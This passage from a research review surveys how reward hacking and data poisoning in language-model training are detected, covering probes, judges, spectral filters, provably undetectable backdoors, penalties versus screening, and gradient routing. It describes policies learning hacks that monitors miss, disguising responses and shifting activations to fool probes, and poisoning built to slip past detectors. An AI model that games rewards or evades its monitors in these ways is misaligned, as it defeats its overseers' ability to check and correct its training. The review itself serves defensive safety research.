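The agent dates the start of hacking but doesn't flag individual rollouts. It does name a suspected pattern, which a defender could turn into a string check. All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The planted biases also left visible traces in the text, which a silently copied answer would not.

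### What the methods cost

Reading logs in this way is cheap. Over four of the runs, the agent used an average of 1.67 million tokens and cost about $0.05 per run. The fixed monitor cost about $0.003. A general coding agent running Claude Opus cost $1.56 and dated the start of hacking less accurately.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) used detectors that look for odd patterns in rewards and actions and add less than 5% to the computation. On games, robot control and similar tasks, the detectors found 81.7% of all hacks, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks. But some of these detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which is seldom available when training a language model.

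For the other methods, the main difference is the work needed for each rollout:

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| String or rule check | A short program run on the output |
| Activation probe | A small classifier on activations the model already produces |
| Text monitor | A language model reads the whole rollout |
| Truncated-reasoning test | Several short answers at every cutoff |
| GRIFT | A gradient for every rollout, plus a judge that reads 32 of them |

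A probe can use less compute than a text monitor, even if it catches nothing the monitor misses. That difference matters when a training run produces millions of rollouts, although someone still has to collect the labels to train the probe.

### Which hacks might need internals?

Saving compute with a probe is of little use if the probe misses new hacks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared probes and language-model judges on a task where Qwen3-4B wrote short biographies. The reward put too much weight on the number of facts, so the model learned to invent them. The probe found 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The best setup with a judge suppressed the hacking, although policies can also learn to fool judges. The probe's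 training data came from other tasks, so better data might have narrowed the gap.

A reader who knows the subject can at least spot invented facts. Implicit hacking is a stronger case for using model internals, especially when the leaked answer is also correct. GRIFT outperformed text monitors on leaked-answer problems, which supports this case, but those monitors were weak by current standards. The truncated-reasoning test also detects such hacks without internals, at least when the model writes out its reasoning. A more convincing test would give a current language model and a gradient-based detector the same leaked-answer rollouts, matched for difficulty, and count the hacks that only the detector catches.

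## How did these detectors fare against poisoning attacks that adapted?

Most attackers in the earlier tests did not account for the detectors. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense, are a harder test, and the detectors have mostly failed it. When Tran and colleagues introduced spectral signatures, they argued that the signature was a barrier to designing backdoors. Within a year, an attack got about half to two thirds of its poisoned images past the method. A later attack did even better without any control over training.

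### Outlier filters

The simplest defense is to discard samples that look unusual and train on the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on linear classifiers. Two measured a sample's distance from its class average, and the other three used its loss, its distance from the main directions of variation, and its distance from its nearest neighbors. Older attacks, whose designers had not considered defenses, all failed. New attacks designed to evade the filters added 3% poisoned data and raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

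Adaptive attacks broke the assumption that a bad sample looks odd. A poisoned sample can lie far from all the clean data and still have close neighbors if those neighbors are also poisoned. A policy that has settled on one exploit produces the same pattern in its episodes without any planning.

The attacks also defeated detectors that assume a model fits bad samples poorly. Koh and colleagues found harmful poison that had a low loss under the poisoned model, so discarding high-loss samples didn't remove it. Self-influence scores can miss backdoor samples for the same reason.

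The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. Real attackers usually know less, but Koh and colleagues wanted defenses that work even against a well-informed one. They acknowledge that a human expert might find the poisoned samples strange.

### An attacker who trains the network

Spectral signatures and activation clustering depend on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean samples form distinct groups in a network's activations. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, broke this assumption by giving the attacker control of training. They trained a network to learn the backdoor while making its activations on poisoned and clean images indistinguishable.

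The table shows how spectral signatures did against an ordinary backdoor and the adapted one. DenseNet and VGG are image networks.

| Network and images | Poisoned images | Left after filtering: ordinary | Left after filtering: adapted | Attack success after retraining: ordinary | Attack success after retraining: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,241 | 37 | 1,406 | 1.1% | 97.3% |
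| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,241 | 54 | 1,050 | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 1,844 | 27 | 1,263 | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 1,844 | 11 | 1,004 | 0.3% | 90.3% |

The filter did no better overall than random removal. On CIFAR-10, the poison made up 31% of the class, so the usual rule of removing 1.5 times that share took out 46.5% of the class. Removing the same number of images at random would have left about 1,200 poisoned images, which is between the two results in the table. On the traffic signs, random removal would have left only about 570.

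Activation clustering also failed against the adapted attack, which succeeded 74–96% of the time after filtering and retraining, compared with at most 1.9% for the ordinary backdoor. The test even favored the defender, who always discarded the cluster with the larger share of poison.

However, the disguise was in the network, so a defender who trained a new network on the same images and examined its activations should get results close to those for the ordinary backdoor. The attack is a threat mainly when somebody else supplies the trained model. It would also matter if training itself favored activations that look normal, as it might when developers penalize a policy for triggering an activation monitor.

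### An attacker who controls only the data

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that an attacker can weaken the separation without altering the training process. An ordinary trigger is easy to find because the network learns it as a strong shortcut that overrides everything else in the image. Their poison forces the network to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary features, and it varies enough that the poisoned images don't cluster.

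They used 150 mislabeled images in a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000. The table compares six standard attacks with their two adaptive ones.

| Detector | Poison removed: standard attacks | Poison removed: adaptive attacks | Success of adaptive attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 98% |
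| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

The SPECTRE result matters most because SPECTRE had found nearly all the poison in every standard attack. The attacker needed to know roughly how the detectors work and to control a few hundred images, but did not need access to the defender's network.

For at least one of the two attacks, disguising the poison more heavily made the attack less successful. A version with a weaker disguise than the one in the table succeeded 89% of the time without a defense, but SPECTRE found 67% of its poison. The version in the table succeeded 76.5% of the time. With the heaviest disguise, SPECTRE found none of the poison, but the success rate fell to 56.5%.

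The disguised poison also became easier to detect as it became more common. With 1,000 poisoned images, the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the disguise, and detection improved considerably. This is mildly encouraging for reward hacking, since a spreading hack becomes common too, but spectral scores reverse once hacks are the majority. Qi and colleagues also found that a boundary fitted with the true labels still showed some difference between poisoned and clean activations, which the unsupervised detectors couldn't use.

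Poisoning can even work without a visible trigger or a false label. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) made poisoned images that look like ordinary, correctly labeled members of their class. The attacker reveals the trigger only after training. Across ten pairs of image classes, adding the trigger reduced the poisoned model's accuracy on the affected images to 44% on average, compared with 99% for a clean model.

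Saha and colleagues then ran spectral signatures on 800 clean and 100 poisoned images and told the method which class to search. It removed 135 images per pair. In eight of the ten pairs, none of the removed images were poisoned; in the other two, 55 and 8 were. Random removal would have caught about 15 per pair, so in most pairs the poisoned images looked more typical of the class than many clean ones.

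The attacker had to know which pretrained network the victim would build on. The attack was weaker when the victim retrained more of the network's layers, because the activations then moved away from those the attacker had planned for. A policy's activations also change during reinforcement learning, so an attacker would have trouble predicting them. This wouldn't limit the policy itself, because its rollouts are produced with the current network.

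### Poisoned preferences

In language models, some poison has passed the detectors without being adapted to them. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in some of the pairs used for direct preference optimization. In the backdoor version, they also added a trigger to the prompt. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, was enough to make a model give harmful answers when the trigger was present.

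They tried several detectors on models trained with 5% poison:

- **Spectral signatures:** the poisoned pairs did not separate from the clean ones, even though the model had learned the backdoor.
- **Gradient clustering:** the only clusters made up mostly of poison contained one to five pairs each.
- **Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss:** this missed most of the poison.
- **Removing pairs with the lowest loss:** this caught 60% of one kind of poison but did poorly on two others.

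The attacker had to be able to swap preference labels. The most efficient version also required a model trained on the clean data, which the attacker used to choose the most influential pairs. These results suggest that latent separability is less reliable in language models than in image classifiers, though they come from one preference dataset and models with about seven billion parameters.

### Poisoned rewards

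In the poisoning experiment closest to reward hacking, the attacker corrupts the reward itself. *Insider Training*, by Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues for LASR Labs, a research program in London, studied an attacker inside an AI company. This attacker could be an employee, or a misaligned model that writes training data or grades answers. The attacker wants the model being trained to favor a chosen subject, either turkeys or the United Kingdom, while training appears to teach it to write concisely.

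One attack used supervised fine-tuning on answers that didn't openly refer to the subject. The other used GRPO with a grader that secretly rewarded praise for the subject, and added prompts that gave the model a chance to praise it. The defender knew neither the goal nor the method. The table shows the share of poisoned samples each filter caught, with its false-alarm rate on clean samples in brackets.

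| Attack | Language-model judge | Unusual word frequencies | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, turkeys | 19% (0%) | 32% (1%) | 68% (1%) |
| Reinforcement learning, UK, custom prompts | 7% (3%) | 11% (1%) | 6% (0%) |
| Reinforcement learning, UK, existing prompts | 23% (16%) | 6% (3%) | 11% (0%) |
| Fine-tuning, turkeys | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, UK | 10% | 6% | 7% |

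The filters did better against the reinforcement-learning attack, but only the result for turkeys is good. Turkeys were probably easier to detect because only 0.1% of the original dataset mentioned them, while 2.2% mentioned the UK. Against fine-tuning, the filters did about as well as discarding a random tenth of the data. They had little chance of doing better because every sample was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for poisoned samples to stand out from.

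Filtering reduced the model's preference for the chosen subject after reinforcement learning. In the UK cases, though, removing data at random reduced it by about as much, so the filters' selection of data may have contributed nothing.

False alarms were a further problem. Draganov and colleagues set the word-frequency filter to flag 10% of clean samples, then applied it to a legitimate dataset of harmful prompts, of the kind developers use to teach models to refuse. It flagged 77.6% of them because it detected unusual data without distinguishing poisoned samples from legitimate ones.

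These filters ran on the prompts before training began. They had no access to the rollouts or their rewards, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a monitor would work during training.

### When every sample looks harmless

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, made the fine-tuning attack work across different models and tested it against 11 defenses. The poisoned datasets consist of short, innocuous answers to everyday questions, but models trained on them come to favor a chosen country, religion or politician. None of the defenses reliably stopped this, including a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and another that rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on labeled examples identified a sample's source correctly only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible sources.

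Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE were among the defenses that failed, but the test put them at a disadvantage. They used embeddings from a separate text model, so they had no access to the activations in which training might have amplified the poison. Most experiments also used entirely poisoned datasets, which left no clean samples for comparison. The result is much stronger evidence against detecting poison by reading the samples than against detecting it by examining the trained network.

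The attacker must control the model that generates the training data and poison a large share of that data. In the tests that mixed in clean samples, the attack's strength depended on the percentage of samples that were poisoned, not their number. Reinforcement learning can meet both conditions because the policy generates its own rollouts and can learn to hack in most of them.

### Provably undetectable backdoors

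Experiments can't rule out a better detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) wanted to end the "cat-and-mouse games" between attackers and defenders by proving that some backdoors are undetectable.

A dishonest company hired to train a classifier can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets it change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. For two simple kinds of network, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one, even with all the parameters and the training data. The proofs assume that certain problems from cryptography and statistics are too hard to solve efficiently.

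*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The backdoor lets the trainer change an input considerably while barely changing the output. The network's first layer must be a random matrix that stays fixed during training and compresses n input numbers to m. The later layers must not amplify or shrink differences between inputs too much.

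The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks, which limits how well any test can tell them apart, is then of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100 and the ignored factors are about 1, the distance is 0.1. Given one network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, no test would be right more than 55% of the time.

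These theorems don't carry over to reward-hacked rollouts because they assume a different dishonest party. In the theorems, the company that trains the model plants the backdoor by choosing the random numbers that training starts from. In the constructions where even the parameters don't reveal the backdoor, the company otherwise follows the normal training procedure. No training sample is bad, so even a perfect sample filter would find nothing. In reinforcement learning, the developers choose the random numbers, and the policy controls only its rollouts.

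Reward hacks also differ from undetectable backdoors in frequency. The inputs that activate an undetectable backdoor must almost never occur in ordinary data, or testing would expose it, whereas a reward hack has to occur during training to earn reward and be reinforced. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. Qi and colleagues later showed that such poison can evade that detector, but nobody has proved that it can evade every detector.

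### What stronger defenses cost

One response has been to improve the statistics, as SPECTRE did with robust whitening. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that an attacker can place the poison so that the same filter, with ordinary whitening or none, fails to reduce the poisoned share of the data. SPECTRE's guarantee still holds, but only if the poisoned and clean samples are far enough apart, so robust whitening can't restore a difference that the attacker has removed. SPECTRE's main drawback is the number of samples it needs.

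An active defense changes training to make the poison easier to detect. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) proposes confusion training, which disrupts the network's learning of ordinary features so that what it still learns is likely to be the backdoor. The method requires extra training and a small set of samples known to be clean. Developers could audit rollouts to get such a set, but they would have to keep renewing it as the policy changed.

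The gradient-entropy score of Zhao and colleagues caught all the poison in their main tests, but those tests used standard attacks, so they don't show how the method would do against poison designed to have low entropy. The score doesn't need most of the data to be clean. It takes 20–50 milliseconds per sample for a model with seven billion parameters, so a batch of 1,024 would take 20 to 51 seconds, though long rollouts would take more time than the short answers in their tests.

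Certified defenses offer a guarantee instead of a detection rate. Khaddaj and colleagues describe them as certifying that no attack within a fixed budget, such as a maximum number of changed samples, will succeed. A defender can obtain this guarantee by training many models on separate parts of the data and letting them vote, so that each poisoned sample affects only one vote. However, each model then learns from less data. The guarantee would also be of little use in reinforcement learning, because every model could discover the same loophole independently.

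*TraceGuard* (2026) suggests looking for features that an attack can't suppress without becoming much weaker, since attackers have repeatedly removed features that only happened to distinguish their poison. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) provides a small test of this idea. Its audit looks for strings that recur in a fine-tuned model's answers but not in the original model's, so it requires access to both models. An attacker who knew this tried to disguise the strings in 12 poisoned models. The attack's success rate fell in all 12, by a median of 56 percentage points, and the audit still detected the two attacks that succeeded.

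One of those two was close, with only four of 90 documents above the detection threshold. In 11 of the 12 models, the disguise also changed which string the audit ranked as most suspicious, so an alarm could point investigators to the wrong word. The test covered one family of models and one type of target.

A reward hack depends on its loophole no matter how much the policy changes its reasoning, coding style or activations. Checking for this dependence requires evaluating each rollout again with the loophole closed, and the developers must already know which loophole to close.

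## What happens when flagged rollouts are removed or penalized?

Developers seldom know every loophole in advance, so they usually have to rely on flags from an imperfect monitor. They can screen the flagged rollouts (leave them out of the update) or penalize them (lower their reward). In several experiments, both approaches suppressed the hacks that the monitor caught, but the policy then learned hacks that the monitor couldn't detect.

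### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose 5% of the 1,024 rollouts in a batch are hacks, or about 51. A monitor that catches 80% of hacks and wrongly flags 10% of honest rollouts will flag about 41 hacks and 97 honest rollouts, 138 in all. Fewer than a third of the flagged rollouts are hacks. Removing all 138 still reduces the hacked share from 5% to about 1.2%, because only about 10 hacks remain among the other 886 rollouts.

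With a fixed dataset, that could be enough to prevent a backdoor. But in reinforcement learning, the ten remaining hacks still earn reward, and GRPO may give each of them more weight than before. Suppose four of the 16 rollouts on a hard prompt are hacks and the other 12 fail without hacking. Each hack has an advantage of about 1.73. If the monitor removes three hacks and the trainer recalculates the advantages from the 13 rollouts left, the remaining hack's advantage rises to 3.46. Screening has then removed three quarters of the hacks but only half of their total advantage.

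A penalty keeps the flagged rollouts in the group. If each flagged hack gets a reward of −1 instead of 1, its advantage is −1.81, so the update makes it less likely. The hack that the monitor missed has an advantage of 2.32, and the honest failures have 0.26. Penalties therefore teach the policy to avoid what the monitor flags, while screening only stops reinforcing it.

### Selection without an attacker

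Monitors catch some hacks more easily than others. Suppose that in 1,000 rollouts, hack A appears in 90 and the monitor catches 90% of those, while hack B appears in 10 and the monitor catches 10% of those. The monitor catches 82% of all hacks, but about nine rollouts of each kind remain, so the two hacks are equally common after screening.

An attempt at B is nine times as likely to escape detection as an attempt at A, so training favors B at every step. If B becomes as common as A, the same monitor catches half of all hacks, and if B replaces A completely, it catches 10%.

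The outcome resembles that of the adaptive poisoning attacks, in which the attackers knew roughly how the detectors worked. A policy can get there without knowing how the monitor works or intending to evade it, because it produces varied rollouts and training reinforces the ones that earn reward without being flagged.

Training can reinforce only behavior that the policy already produces at least occasionally, whereas an attacker can design a disguise before submitting any data. But the policy gets feedback on every rollout, while a poisoning attacker may get none until the victim has finished training. Tests that filter a fixed set of answers once, such as the fine-tuning experiment with GRIFT, give the policy no chance to adapt to the filter.

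### When does hacking still pay?

A simple condition shows when a penalty is too weak. Let an honest success or an undetected hack earn 1 and an honest failure earn 0. Let p be the chance that the monitor detects a hack, and let a detected hack earn −c. If honest attempts succeed with probability q, hacking has the higher average reward when

(1 − p) − pc > q

At c = 0, a detected hack loses its reward but gets no further penalty. A c of roughly 0.5 corresponds to the stronger version of the scaling method that Wu and Tang used, which turned a hack's reward of 3.5 into about −1.6. The table assumes that honest attempts succeed 20% of the time.

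| Chance of detection (p) | Average reward for hacking, c = 0 | Average reward for hacking, c = 1 | Penalty at which honest work pays equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.8 | None needed |
| 80% | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 |

A penalty of 1 is more than enough to deter hack A, but hack B still earns an average reward of 0.8, four times as much as honest work. Raising the penalty to 7 would remove that advantage if the monitor never flagged honest rollouts. If it also flags 10% of them, it flags honest work as often as B. A larger penalty then lowers both averages equally, so no penalty can give honest work a higher average reward than B.

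The condition also applies to each prompt separately, since GRPO compares rollouts for the same prompt. On a task that the policy can't yet solve, q is zero, so GRPO reinforces hacking whenever its average reward is positive.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) gives a more general model in which cheating can be overt or concealed, and concealment reduces the payoff. When a task has no honest solution, a penalty favors concealed cheating over overt cheating whenever concealment reduces the payoff by less than the penalty it avoids. Developers could instead reward an AI for reporting the problem, but if concealment reduces the payoff only slightly and is hard to detect, that reward has to be almost as large as the reward for completing a task.

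Using several monitors helps only if they miss different hacks. Suppose three monitors each catch half of the concealed hacks. If their misses are independent, together they catch 87.5%. If 30% of the hacks fall in a blind spot that all three share, and their other misses are independent, together they catch about 68%. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot raise the total above 70%.

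### How real monitors performed

Wong and colleagues tested penalties and screening in three environments with Qwen3-4B, a small model that they trained without written reasoning. The coding environment has the same loophole as the grid puzzle. In the medical environment, each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model gets a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, so it can get reward through flattery. The third environment is the biography task, where the model learned to invent facts.

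The experiments in the coding environment used two realistic monitors. One was an activation probe trained to recognize deception in unrelated text. It caught 51% of hacks in a test before training and wrongly flagged about 10% of other responses. The other was a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, which received a description of the scoring process but not of the loophole. It caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses.

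Penalties based on either monitor, the judge or the probe, failed in most runs. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model had almost stopped giving correct answers. Models trained with the judge penalty solved slightly more problems than before training, and those trained with the probe penalty solved slightly fewer. Both did far worse than models trained without the loophole.

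Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, made by reversing some of the true labels at random, did as well as or better than real monitors, even when the real ones had been more accurate before training. A policy can learn to produce more of the responses that a real monitor misjudges, but it can't learn to exploit random mistakes.

The coding rewards also provide a check on the incentive condition. A response earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests, and a flag cost it 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack therefore earned 0.5 when detected and 3.5 otherwise, an average of 0.8. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking usually began to spread. Wong and colleagues put their average reward at about 1.25, which matches

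0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

if the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts. So honest work should win. At the starting success rate of about 20%, however, the same calculation gives 0.8, exactly the average for hacking. With a 70% accurate monitor, hacking would earn 1.4 and honest work only 0.65, even at the higher success rate.

Raising the honest success rate should therefore reduce hacking, and it did. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on an easier set, where the starting success rate was 49%. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average in the easier set. Doubling the length of the runs on easy problems barely changed the final hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than postpone hacking.

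### How policies exploited the judge

Policies often exploited simple flaws in the judge. In runs without a monitor, 5% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with the judge. The share of hacks that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks with these features, but each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so no single trick explains the failures.

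The disguises also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs where the original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%. The judges seem to share weaknesses, which limits how much combining monitors can help.

A more capable judge, GLM 5.1, remained more effective during training than Qwen, although their accuracy beforehand was almost the same. Models trained with GLM solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with Qwen. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

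Results also varied a lot between runs. In an earlier round of coding experiments with only three random seeds, most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or reached a hacking rate of 40–60%. A penalty from a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy prevented widespread hacking in two runs and failed in the third. In one failed run with a judge, responses grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long responses.

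A probe did much better in that earlier round, with no hacking in any of the three runs that used it as a penalty. Unlike the deception probe, it was trained on examples of this loophole. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop paper on the coding and medical environments, also reported more favorable results. Its best interventions matched training without a loophole and caused no significant increase in hacking. The later tests used ten seeds and probes trained on other data, and they are closer to the situation of a defender who doesn't know the loophole.

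### Screening compared with penalties

Wong and colleagues varied how much the monitor influenced training. They changed the penalty size and the flagging threshold, and compared fixed penalties with screening and with penalties proportional to the monitor's score. To measure this influence, they divided the size of the monitor's penalty by the rest of the reward and averaged the result over the first 20 steps.

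Stronger influence reduced hacking, with a correlation of −0.65, but it also favored changes in the policy's activations that lowered the probe's score. At the largest proportional penalty, 40% of the runs with a probe deteriorated until the model gave only incorrect answers. Under weak penalties, the policy learned to hack even without evading the monitor.

Screening with a probe prevented these changes in the activations, probably because a screened rollout has no effect on the advantages, so the policy is never penalized for a high probe score. But screening didn't prevent selection for hacks that the probe could not recognize from the start, and some policies still learned them. When a judge flagged the rollouts instead, screening was no better than a penalty.

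Screening can also fail by removing too much. In one of the earlier runs, the monitor flagged more than half of the rollouts, leaving a small batch where the undetected hacks had more influence.

A poor monitor with many false alarms can still be useful. In the medical environment, the probe at its original threshold caught 18% of hacks and wrongly flagged 10% of other responses. If a quarter of all responses are hacks, removing the flagged ones would reduce the share of hacks to 23%. At a lower threshold, the probe caught 75% of hacks and wrongly flagged 48% of other responses, which would reduce the share of hacks to 14%.

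Wong and colleagues combined the lower threshold with screening and easier problems. This reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The original probe penalty had not reduced hacking. However, they chose the new threshold using labeled examples from the same environment, which a defender facing an unknown loophole wouldn't have.

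Results were worse on the biography task, where the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 points. A better judge with a lower threshold reduced it by 86.2 points, but only 32% of the facts in the resulting biographies were correct, compared with 49% after training without the loophole.

### What changed inside the penalized models

A policy can evade a probe by writing different responses or by changing the activations that accompany the same response. Wong and colleagues distinguished between the two by running each response through both the trained model and the original one. Because the text is identical, a lower probe score in the trained model means the activations have changed.

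In every set of runs with a probe penalty, the policy first learned hacks that the probe already scored too low in the original model. The activations changed only after hacking had become common. By the end of training, the probe scored the same text 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, when applied to the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. The training algorithm had no access to the probe's internals, so the penalties alone were enough to produce this change.

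Probes can also deteriorate without any visible hacking, so a defender who looked only at the hacking rate would miss it. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs and then used it as a penalty. It suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in runs with new seeds. Its scores for identical text didn't change in the repeated runs, but they fell by 0.32 with new seeds.

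Ustaomeroglu and Qu found something similar when they added the monitor's score directly to the loss, which gives training a gradient for changing the activations to lower that score. Most of these monitors suppressed hacking at first but failed later. By step 720, all of them failed to flag known hacks when used at their original thresholds, even in runs where the model rarely hacked. Penalties applied through the reward kept hacking near zero in all three runs that used them.

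Some of this change may occur without evasion. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared the best direction for a probe before training and after 150 updates. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 when training used the probe's gradient directly, and 0.65–0.75 for the other trained models. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that activations drift during reinforcement learning with or without a penalty from a detector. Defenders therefore have to retest a probe during training even if they use it only for monitoring.

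### Training on perfectly filtered rollouts

Filtering may not prevent reward hacking even when the labels are perfect. In the earlier coding experiments, screening out every successful hack still let the hacking rate rise to 0.9%, while penalizing those hacks using the same labels kept it near zero. Attempts to replace the tests passed the screening if they failed or if the accompanying solution was correct. Training reinforced some of these attempts, and they became more common.

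Another experiment from 2025 deliberately produced a larger effect. The researchers generated answers with a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every answer that contained a hack, and trained the model on the rest without that prompt. The model still hacked more afterwards. A likely reason is that the reasoning behind the remaining answers still discussed the tests and ways of passing them unusually often. A filter that checks only outcomes leaves such reasoning in the data.

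### Confining hacks to removable parameters

Developers can also use a monitor's flags without changing the reward or discarding any rollouts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* does this with a method called GRAFT:

1. Freeze the original model and add two sets of trainable parameters to each layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
2. Generate rollouts with both adapters switched on, and reward them as usual.
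3. If the monitor doesn't flag a rollout, let it update both adapters. If it does, let it update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
4. Also train the retain adapter by itself, usually on a related task without a loophole, so that it learns to work alone.
5. Delete the forget adapter after training.

Under GRAFT, the policy still earns full reward for a flagged hack during training, so it gains nothing by switching to one that the monitor misses. GRAFT removes the hack afterwards. In the earlier example, penalizing hack A would instead make hack B relatively more attractive.

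The main test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with an editable checking program. The monitor caught every hack that replaced the check with one that always passes, but missed every other kind, such as deleting the rule that each number may be used only once.

With a penalty, the policy stopped making the trivial replacements but deleted the rule in about 26% of rollouts. The monitor would have reported no hacking. With GRAFT, the policy used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts during training. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, 1.6% of rollouts contained a hack of any kind. The undetectable hacks never spread, probably because the policy was already earning reward from the detectable one.

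The flags were essential, because when all rollouts updated both adapters, deleting one at the end left a model that still hacked about 22% of the time. GRAFT also improved honest problem-solving by about 16 percentage points according to the main text and 19 according to an appendix.

The researchers also trained a small model, with 135 million parameters, on six toy tasks. In one, the model answered questions about the colors of objects and earned extra reward for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". When flagged answers were penalized, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering nearly eliminated detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones, while GRAFT reduced both.

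GRAFT has several weaknesses:

- **Too much hacking.** If every rollout is a hack, the model never practices the real task. On one version of a sorting task, a penalty taught more sorting than GRAFT did.
- **Lost skills.** Honest rollouts update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can also remove useful abilities.
- **Hacks that have little in common.** The method relies on detected hacks teaching the forget adapter something that also covers undetected ones. When the researchers swapped the detectable and undetectable words in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time.

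The reinforcement-learning tests also used only simple, rule-based monitors. The researchers deliberately chose settings in which penalties lead to undetected hacking, so the results don't show how common that problem is. In a version of Countdown-Code where only half of the prompts had a loophole, a simpler method did about as well as GRAFT. That method adds a prompt that permits or requests hacking during training and removes it afterwards.

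### Predicting when a filter will be needed

All of these interventions work best before hacking dominates, and SimHack, a simulator from Deng and colleagues, can help estimate how long a defender has before then. For each prompt, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes, then adjusts the probabilities for all prompts. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible times for the onset of hacking, defined as the point at which half of the rollouts are hacks.

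Its forecasts carried over from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion, and missed the median onset by 11.3% on average. Using five actual runs to predict the median of five others from the same setup gave a larger error of 23.5%.

The forecasts can also help developers choose a safer setup. Four prompt orders selected with the simulator delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. Presenting easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many of the alternatives did. Easier problems are otherwise beneficial, but this order concentrates the hard problems later in training, where there are few honest successes to compete with hacks.

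More rollouts per prompt also led to earlier hacking. Larger groups are more likely to contain a hack. If a policy hacks once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one hack is 1.6% with 16 rollouts and 6.2% with 64.

A defender would need to start filtering well before the predicted onset. SimHack also simulates the hacking rate at earlier steps, so it could be used to estimate when hacks will reach 1% or 5% of the batch, but its main accuracy figures are for the 50% point. EleutherAI has tried to estimate the rates of rare exploits directly by prompting a model with reasoning that makes them more likely, then correcting for the increase. Early in training, its estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

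SimHack's forecasts also describe training without a monitor, and a filter would change which hacks spread.
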